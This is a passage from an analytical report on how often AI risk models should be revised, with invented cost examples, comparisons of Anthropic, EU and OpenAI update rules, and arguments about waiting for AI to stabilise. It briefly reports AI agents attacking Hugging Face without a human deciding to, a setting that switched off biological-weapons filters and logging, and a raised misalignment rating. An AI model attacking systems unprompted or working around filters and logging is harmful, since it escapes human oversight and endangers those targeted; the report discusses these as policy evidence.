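When a is 5, the detailed model is slightly better. The two are equally good at 7.2, and above that the light model is better because the company can afford to update it more often. The detailed model is worth its cost until a reaches about 15, and the light model until about 26. If a is between 15 and 26, a company that had considered only the detailed model would wrongly conclude that risk modelling was a waste of money.

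Faster decay is therefore first a reason to update more often and do less work each time. It becomes a reason to stop only when even the light model is no longer worth updating. But this result depends heavily on how much accuracy is lost by using the light model. With a = 20, the light model is no longer worth updating if that fixed loss is more than 15 instead of 12, and hardly anyone has measured this loss for a real risk model.

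Building a model once and never updating it doesn't avoid the problem. With a = 20, the detailed model would lose all its value in 1.75 months. By then it would have produced a total value of about 31, less than the 40 it cost. In this calculation, a model that isn't worth maintaining isn't worth building once either, because the test is the same and a first version usually costs more than an update.

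### What the formula leaves out

The loss from using an outdated model rarely grows at a steady rate. In the earlier example of a $500 million limit, if harm doubles every four months, the regulator's decision stays right for about seven months, so the regulator should update the model shortly before then. An earlier update would cost money without changing the decision.

Capability also increases in jumps, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. The formula still gives a reasonable average, but on a fixed schedule, a jump just after an update can leave the model wrong for most of the interval before the next one.

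The formula assumes that an update makes the model fully current, which is too optimistic if the evidence is also out of date. Suppose each update removes only half of the accumulated loss, because the benchmark used to set some of the parameters no longer distinguishes between AI systems. The average loss at any update interval is then three times as large. With a = 5, the best interval for the detailed model falls from 4 months to 2.3, and its net value falls from 15 to almost nothing. It may then be better to pay for a new benchmark than for more frequent updates.

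Errors in different models can also be correlated. A company with nine risk models might calculate a revision interval for each and spread the updates over the year. But if all nine rely on the same benchmark, a single release can make them outdated at the same time. A team that can update two models a month would need four and a half months to revise them all, and by then the first ones may be out of date again.

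U should also include the time people spend reading the result. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes risk reports, but points out that each one means another 186 pages to read, almost all of it new. A short list of changes would reduce that time.

### Calendars and triggers

A team can update its model on fixed dates or wait for an update trigger. The participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than the calendar alone. A fixed schedule can be too slow when AI is changing quickly and can waste effort when little has changed. Their candidates for triggers were

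- the release of a significantly more capable AI system
- a documented attack campaign of a new kind
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- the failure of one of the model's core assumptions.

These triggers differ in how much warning they give. A release or an evaluation can come before any harm, but a documented attack means somebody has already used the new method. A failed assumption may not make the news, so it works as a trigger only if somebody regularly checks the assumptions against new evidence.

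This invented example compares the approaches, again in thousands of dollars. Three important changes happen in a year, and each costs the company 20 a month until it updates its light model. Each update costs 10. This is equivalent to a = 5, so the best fixed interval is two months.

| Policy | Cost of updates in a year | Loss from outdated figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every two months | 60 | 60 | 120 |
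| Triggers that catch all three changes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Triggers that miss one change for six months | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| The same imperfect triggers, plus an update every six months | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Revising only when a trigger fires would cut the cost by three-quarters if the triggers caught every change, but a single missed change is enough to make this approach cost more than revising on a fixed schedule. Adding a scheduled update every six months limits the damage because a missed change then goes uncorrected for three months on average. This combination is probably the best choice for a team that doesn't fully trust its triggers.

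False alarms usually do less harm than missed changes. If the company also had three false alarms a year and responded to each with a full update, the total for the combined policy would rise from 100 to 130. If it first checked each of the five alarms, at 1 per check, the total would be 105. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes such a check in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer would use training compute as a first signal, then compare the new system with a reference model to see whether its relevant capabilities had materially changed. The comparison matters more because training compute has become a weaker guide to capability.

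Whether to act on an uncertain alarm depends on how long the model would otherwise stay wrong. An immediate update pays if

chance that the alarm is real × monthly loss × months until the next scheduled update > U.

With a monthly loss of 20 and three months to wait, the company should update the light model if the chance is above 17%, and the detailed model only if it is above 67%. A model that is quick to update therefore lets a team respond to weak signals that it would have to ignore if each update took weeks.

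### Changes that set off no alarm

A trigger for revision can miss a serious problem, as happened when Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed on contractor chats. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging, so the affected chats never reached any review. About 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic's first regular risk report, in February 2026, also missed the problem because the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. Scheduled reviews can catch what triggers miss only if reviewers look for risks that were not on their previous list.

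Revision triggers tied to test scores can fail too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research no longer register gains in capability. A rule that required an update whenever those scores rose by a set amount would stop triggering updates even as the systems became more capable.

Companies sometimes have reasons not to report problems they know about. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the aviation industry uses because companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators. A similar body for AI could collect reports of incidents and near misses and tell modellers when an assumption needs checking.

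### Who decides that an update is due

Most triggers contain a word that somebody has to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to judge how much an AI system must help an attacker before the help counts. Someone must also judge when a system is "significantly more capable". The developer usually knows the most about the system, but it also pays for the update and may have to delay a release because of the result.

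At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision on a risk report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. According to Anthropic, the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks.

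The trust can also request an external review, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for improving transparency but cautions that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

The August decision to raise the misalignment rating required judgment. A Claude model with access to internal messages reviewed the report and described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Outsiders learned of this disagreement because the company published a change. If it had decided against raising the rating, they might have seen only the same rating as before. Companies could address this by keeping a record of the alarms they decided not to act on, with reasons, and showing it to an outside reviewer.

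### Intervals in current rules

Current rules mostly combine a calendar with triggers, though the intervals differ a lot.

| Rule | Regular interval | What requires an update sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| EU code: the company's safety framework | At most 12 months | Doubts about whether the framework is adequate or the company is following it |
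| EU code: reports on the most capable models | At most 6 months, with exceptions | A new release or a significant update |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | None for individual models | A new frontier model, or a major change in how an existing one is used |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | Shorter updates, with no fixed dates |

Anthropic's triggers require an analysis of the individual model, not a new risk report. For a public release, the analysis can appear in the model's system card. For an internal model, the company has 30 days from when it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, so a slow determination delays the deadline. Both triggers concern new models, so an incident that reveals an unexpected risk in an existing model would not necessarily require an update before the next regular report.

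*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's voluntary rules for managing severe risks from the most advanced models. The law firm BCLP gives a 12-month limit in its summary of the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must also go through the code's risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

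For its most capable models on the market, a company also has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. The release trigger matters most here, because at AISI's estimated rate cyber capability would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. The drafters say on a Future of Life Institute website that they needed nine months to write the code, so the intervals are unlikely to change quickly if they prove too long.

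OpenAI's approach depends more on events. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. The April 2025 version focuses on planned releases, internal agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and deployment changes that make an earlier assessment inapplicable. The company's warning about GPT-6 Astra in early August 2026 and its "Critical" cyber rating on 1 September fit this approach, since neither had to wait for a scheduled report. But without fixed dates, it is harder for outsiders to say that an assessment is late.

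The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries, comes closest to alternating detailed and light revisions. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. On 15 October 2025, the team published a short update on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and on 25 November it published another on safeguards and risk management. The first update still came more than eight months after the first full report, which is longer than AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber capability.

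### Whether companies met the deadlines

The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy page that it missed an early deadline by three days and used the extra time to get better results from the models it was testing. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

That concern is reasonable, since a poor evaluation can be worse than a slightly late one. But according to the formula, doubling the interval is right only if the cost of an update has quadrupled relative to the rate at which the old one loses value. Good evaluations may well cost more than Anthropic first assumed, but they are less likely to cost four times as much, and AI progress was not slowing down. Anthropic could instead have kept a light check every three months and done the thorough evaluation every six.

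Anthropic has met its deadline under the current policy. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company said it expected to release a new one every three to six months. The policy took effect on 24 February, and the second report appeared on 14 August, ten days before six months had passed. It covered the period to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. If Anthropic waits until then, the evidence in the August report will be seven months old when it is replaced, and cyber capability will have grown by a factor of 2.8 at AISI's rate.

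Updates between regular reports have shortened the wait for some models. Anthropic published a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about four months before the next regular report in August. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred to the August report to explain the increased uncertainty about misalignment. Reusing a recent assessment takes little work and is sound as long as the new model doesn't invalidate the old arguments.

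Meeting a deadline can also reduce a report's quality. The Claude model that reviewed the August report took 24 minutes. It said one section was more reassuring than the evidence supported, and that the report didn't adequately address repeated failures of a system for keeping certain data out of training. Anthropic agreed that both points would have deserved more detail if there had been more time, but published the report anyway. With ten days left, it had little time for a long revision, but it could still have published on time and added a correction a few weeks later.

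Human reviewers need longer. Anthropic now asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) on 8 May, at least 69 days after the February report came out. The review covers the argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had already published its risk report on the more capable Mythos Preview by then.

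The one advantage of the delay was that METR had more evidence than a strict 30-day limit would have allowed. METR criticized the report but agreed with its conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Under the EU code, outsiders have little way of checking whether companies are on time, because the detailed reports go to the AI Office. The office could publish the date of each report without revealing anything sensitive.

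## Whether to wait until AI systems stabilise

A company or government that finds constant revision too expensive could wait to build a risk model until AI systems change more slowly. The arguments for waiting come from work on investment and research in general, not on AI risk models. They are still worth considering because a detailed model is expensive and may soon be obsolete.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

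Economists have a theory of when to postpone decisions that nobody can reverse. It goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version. The owner of a piece of wild land can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. Before the later decision, the owner learns how much developed land and wild land will each be worth. An owner who has waited can then pick the better use, while one who has already built cannot. The value of being able to choose after learning is

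option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where D and W are the future benefits of developed and wild land, and E is the average over all possible futures. This value is never negative, because choosing with more information is on average at least as good as choosing with less. Fisher remarks that generations of analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which leaves the option value out.

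The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

This invented example applies the idea to a risk model. A detailed model costs $100,000. A year from now, AI systems will either have settled down, making the model worth $180,000 from then on, or have changed so much that it is worth only $40,000. Each outcome has a 50% chance. A company that builds now can expect a model worth $110,000 on average, a gain of $10,000. A company that waits will build only if systems have settled down, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $80,000, or an expected gain of $40,000. The option to wait is therefore worth the difference, $30,000.

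That calculation ignores the model's value in the first year. If the model would have improved the company's decisions by 35 in that year, the company gains 45 by building now and still gains 40 by waiting. What it learns by waiting is still worth 30, but waiting means giving up 35. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning while one waits from the net value of waiting.

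The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn. Risk modelling involves plenty of uncertainty, and the commitment is largely irreversible because experts cannot recover the hours they spent on an estimate that no longer applies. It is less clear whether a company learns much by waiting.

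### Work that comes too early

The philosopher Toby Ord gave another reason to wait in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). He calls the problem nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then discover that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

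A risk model built early can miss a route to harm that appears later. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine cyber models, all of which start with people who decide to attack someone. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having decided to attack it. A team that had waited until August 2026 would have known to include attacks that no person chose to start.

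However, Ord was writing about a distant problem. He relied on an expert survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. A risk model for the next twelve months doesn't require predicting that far ahead. Ord also argued that some work is more valuable early, such as working out which direction to take, building skills and attracting more people to the field. He accepted that some specialist research might also have to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible.

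A more practical reason to wait is that modelling may take people less work as AI does more of it. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method in which an LLM proposes starting probabilities for a simple statistical model and experts improve them by adding what they know in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on tasks such as clinical classification, which are much better defined than AI risk. Other researchers found that LLMs' estimates leaned towards well-documented subjects and varied from one LLM to another. Jackson and colleagues also expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to spread, which may make human expertise easier to find.

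### A test for building now

Suppose a model costs I to build and yields a benefit of b a month for L months, after which its owner has to rebuild it. (Here b is an amount of money, not the exponent in the shelf-life formula.) A share r of the original work is reusable in the rebuild. A company that builds now pays I now and (1 − r)I for the rebuild. A company that waits L months pays I once, and both then have the same up-to-date model. The company that built early has spent (1 − r)I more, but has received bL in the meantime. Building now therefore pays if

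bL > (1 − r)I.

Let I = 100, b = 10 and L = 6, again in thousands of dollars, so the model yields 60 before the rebuild. If half of the work is reusable, building early costs an extra 50, and the company should build now. If only a fifth is reusable, the extra cost is 80, and the company should wait. The two choices are equally good when r is 0.4.

Anyone paying for a risk model should ask which parts the modellers expect to keep. Lists of attack methods, accounts of how harm happens and records from before criminals used AI have lasted longest. Expert estimates that depend on one benchmark are much harder to reuse once the best AI systems reach its maximum score.

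The price of a full model can also change while the company waits. If the later price is s times today's, the condition becomes bL > (1 − rs)I. The table shows the extra cost of building early at three later prices.

| Price of a full model after six months | Extra cost if half is reusable | Extra cost if a fifth is reusable |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 86 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 120 | 40 | 76 |

If the benefit is 60 and the price falls to 70, waiting is better even if half of the work is reusable. Waiting is better only if the price falls below 80, so AI tools would have to make modelling more than a fifth cheaper within six months. The price could also rise, for example if the company has to hire and train a new team.

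The test's most important assumption is that the company will rebuild the model. If it never would, reusable work has no value, and the benefit of 60 does not cover the full 100. The test also assumes that the model is equally useful in every month until it expires. If its benefit instead falls steadily from 10 a month to nothing, the total is only 30, and the company should wait in both of the original cases. The test does not count anything the company learns by building or by waiting. It also treats L as known, but an average is good enough here, because a model that is equally likely to last two months or ten still yields 60 on average.

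A light model may be worth building even when a detailed one is not. If a light model costs 20 and yields 6 a month for six months, it returns 36, which exceeds its cost even if none of the work is reusable.

### Whether AI systems are stabilising

A plan to wait for AI systems to stabilise needs some evidence that they will. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 (March 2023) scored about 126, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Between successive releases, scores rose by about 9, 12 and then 16 points a year. Four systems are too few to establish that progress is accelerating. A longer series that Epoch AI published in September 2026 shows an average rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither set of figures shows progress levelling off.

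AI capabilities could improve at a steady rate without levelling off. Modellers could then build that rate into their models and revise them less often. But this gives no reason to wait for capabilities to stabilise, since a steady rate is enough to start modelling.

Forecasts from 2026 differ widely on how fast AI will advance. In July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. These are forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level, not of when it will stop changing. AI could keep changing for more than twenty years if the later dates are right, while the earlier date would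 mean that the largest changes could come in the next few years.

A 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Toby Ord as expecting AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If he is right, risk models will stay valid for longer, and building them will be easier to justify under the test above. The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that LLMs can lead to human-level intelligence. If they stall and developers switch to a different kind of system, risk modellers will face a structural change, which is harder to deal with than faster progress.

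Even a real plateau would be hard to recognise. Suppose that systems which advance the state of the art arrive at random, once every four months on average. There is then a 22% chance that none arrives in a given six months, although progress has not slowed. The chance falls to about 5% only over a full year. Risk would also keep changing after the best systems stopped improving, because open-weight systems would take some months to catch up and running costs would continue to fall.

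Waiting longer doesn't change the result of the test, since each further six months without a model has the same gains and losses. With r = 0.5, the company loses 10 each time it puts off building the model for another six months. With r = 0.2, it saves 20 each time, but it may have to make decisions without a detailed model for many years, which would be a good reason to look for a cheaper one.

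### Decisions that cannot wait

Developers continue to release AI systems while risk modellers wait for them to stabilise. An official who approves a release without a risk model has still judged the risk to be acceptable, but nobody else can examine the reasons for that judgement.

Some developers also have legal duties. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they handle severe harms and to report critical safety incidents. The EU's code calls for its signatories to use "state of the art" methods for their risk models.

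These rules leave most of the method open. The EU code does not define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it is. A developer could therefore produce a simple model now and put off a detailed one, although a regulator might later decide that the simple model was not enough. Organisations that neither develop advanced AI nor approve its release have more freedom to wait. An insurer planning a product for 2030, for example, could reasonably wait a year or two before paying for a detailed model.

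Option value can be a reason to delay releasing an AI system, rather than to delay modelling its risks. In Fisher's example, the owner waits because development destroys something that nobody can restore. Publishing a system's weights is similar, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of bringing benefits of 40 and a 20% chance of causing harm of 100. Releasing now is worth 12 on average. If waiting three months loses 5 but lets the developer learn which case is true, waiting is worth 27 on average, because the developer releases the system only if it is safe. If nobody uses the three months to find out, the delay only loses 5. Finding out takes tests and some account of how the system could cause harm.

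### What a company learns by waiting

Fisher states that an option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Some of this learning takes a company no extra effort. It will read about new systems, test results and attacks whether or not it has a risk model, and it may be able to copy a model somebody else has built.

What the company learns by waiting may not be very reliable, though. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 40 because after a year the company knew for certain whether AI systems had settled down. If its information were right only 70% of the time, waiting would be worth 19. Building at once was worth 10, so the option value would fall from 30 to 9. At 60% reliability, it would fall to 2. Six months with little change in AI systems could easily be that unreliable as evidence of a plateau.

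Other information will not arrive in time to be useful. The best check on a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but Jackson and colleagues point out that these models are meant to help prevent the disasters that would test them. Waiting also loses some information, such as how well people perform without AI.

Building a model is a way to learn. Jackson and colleagues note that it clarifies assumptions, reveals missing evidence and identifies bottlenecks before anyone estimates a number. One reader of Ord's essay made a similar point about research, comparing it to software development, where programmers try something small and see how it works before deciding what to do next. A team could spend a week drawing the steps of an attack and discover that it has no evidence on how often defenders notice an intruder. If it had waited, it would probably not have started looking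 for that evidence.

None of this requires a detailed model. A company probably learns most from the early, inexpensive stages, while weeks of expert elicitation mainly make the numbers more precise. If a company is unsure whether to wait, it makes sense to sketch the scenarios now and delay the elicitation until a decision depends on the result.

### What delay costs

Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and even they need practice before they can build a risk model. Ord's point about training applies to them, because skills are worth more the earlier someone acquires them. An idle modelling team will also look for other work. If replacing the team raises the later cost of a model from 100 to 120, building early becomes slightly more attractive, as the table showed, but waiting is still better when only a fifth of the work is reusable.

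A late start is also hard to make up for by spending more, because each step in the modelling depends on the one before. Modellers have to choose scenarios before they can choose indicators, and choose indicators before they can question experts. If these steps take five months and a regulator gets two months' notice of a release, hiring more people will not help much. Ord makes the same point about building a skyscraper one floor at a time, though he is less certain of this argument than of his others. The business examples he knew of suggested that such delays last a couple of years at most. That is short compared with the decades he had in mind, but long compared with the time between AI releases.

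Delay can also make it harder to act on what we learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but does not yet know what effects the technology will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

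Suppose adding a safeguard to an AI system costs 10 before other companies build products on it and 50 afterwards. Adding it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%, because the expected cost of waiting is then more than 10. A rough model that puts the chance between 30% and 60% is enough to justify adding the safeguard now, since that whole range is above 20%.

The Collingridge dilemma only partly supports early modelling, because it also implies that early predictions are unreliable. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. An example for AI would be offering a new system to a few customers before publishing its weights.

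### The case against risk probabilities

Some critics think certain risk estimates should not guide policy, however often modellers revise them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

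Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing sufficiently similar to extinction by AI has happened. The extinction of animal species is weak evidence about whether people will lose control of an AI system. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory, which works reasonably well for asteroids because astronomers know how often small ones hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of technological progress and politics.

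That leaves personal judgement, on which people differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

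A good track record does not show who is right about rare events, because the usual scoring methods can hardly detect exaggerated estimates of them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, in some cases by a factor of thousands. Telling with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The numbers are this large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and even there their scores barely differ.

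Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong but narrow argument against using extinction probabilities in public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that companies may find these probabilities useful, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Their argument applies much less to ordinary cybercrime. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and follow the chain of events, although attackers' motives and new methods remain uncertain.

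For existential risk, Lohn proposes reporting how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence that a star will come up amounts to 1/6, which he calls belief. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. Someone asked for a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, but that number would not show how much is unknown.

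An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have firm evidence, with belief and plausibility both at 25%, or almost no evidence, with belief at 0.1% and plausibility at 99.7%. Waiting to learn more is worth little in the first case but could be worth a lot in the second. A government therefore can't tell from a single probability whether to delay a decision and pay for research.

### Measurement, broad defences and the need to choose

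A government could spend its money on measurement and on defences that make sense at almost any level of AI risk, instead of building a detailed model or waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Faster patching is a good candidate because it also stops attacks that don't involve AI.

Measurements, such as records of how people perform without AI, remain useful even if modellers later change their models. But a government needs some idea of the threat to know which tasks to measure. Jackson and colleagues also call for common standards for reporting evaluations, which would make results from different companies easier to compare.

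Some safety rules do not need a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. For AI, such a rule might require developers to keep dangerous tests off the internet. Fixed guarantees about how an AI system itself will behave are much harder to give, because nobody designed its internal workings by hand.

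A government may find twenty defences that would help whatever the risk from AI turns out to be, but have the budget for only five. To choose among them, it has to estimate how much harm each one prevents, which requires some account of how the harm happens. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

Choosing only policies that help when risk is negligible can also exclude valuable ones. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay agrees with their recommendation but asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. In the following invented example, each defence costs 100.

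| Defence | Benefit if AI adds little risk | Benefit if AI adds a lot of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | 150 | 200 |
| Faster patching | 130 | 260 |
| Isolation of AI tests | 20 | 420 |

Backups and patching are worth their cost whether AI adds a little risk or a lot. Isolating AI tests is not worth its cost if AI adds little risk, so a government that accepted only policies worth their cost in both cases would reject it. But isolating tests is worth its cost on average if the chance that AI adds a lot of risk is above 20%.

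If the government can afford only one of the three, backups are the best choice when that chance is below 25%, patching when it is between 25% and about 41%, and isolation when it is higher. To choose, the government only needs a model good enough to place the chance in one of these ranges. If the experts' estimates run from 5% to 60%, they don't settle the choice, and the government could start with backups or patching while it pays for the measurement most likely to narrow the estimates.
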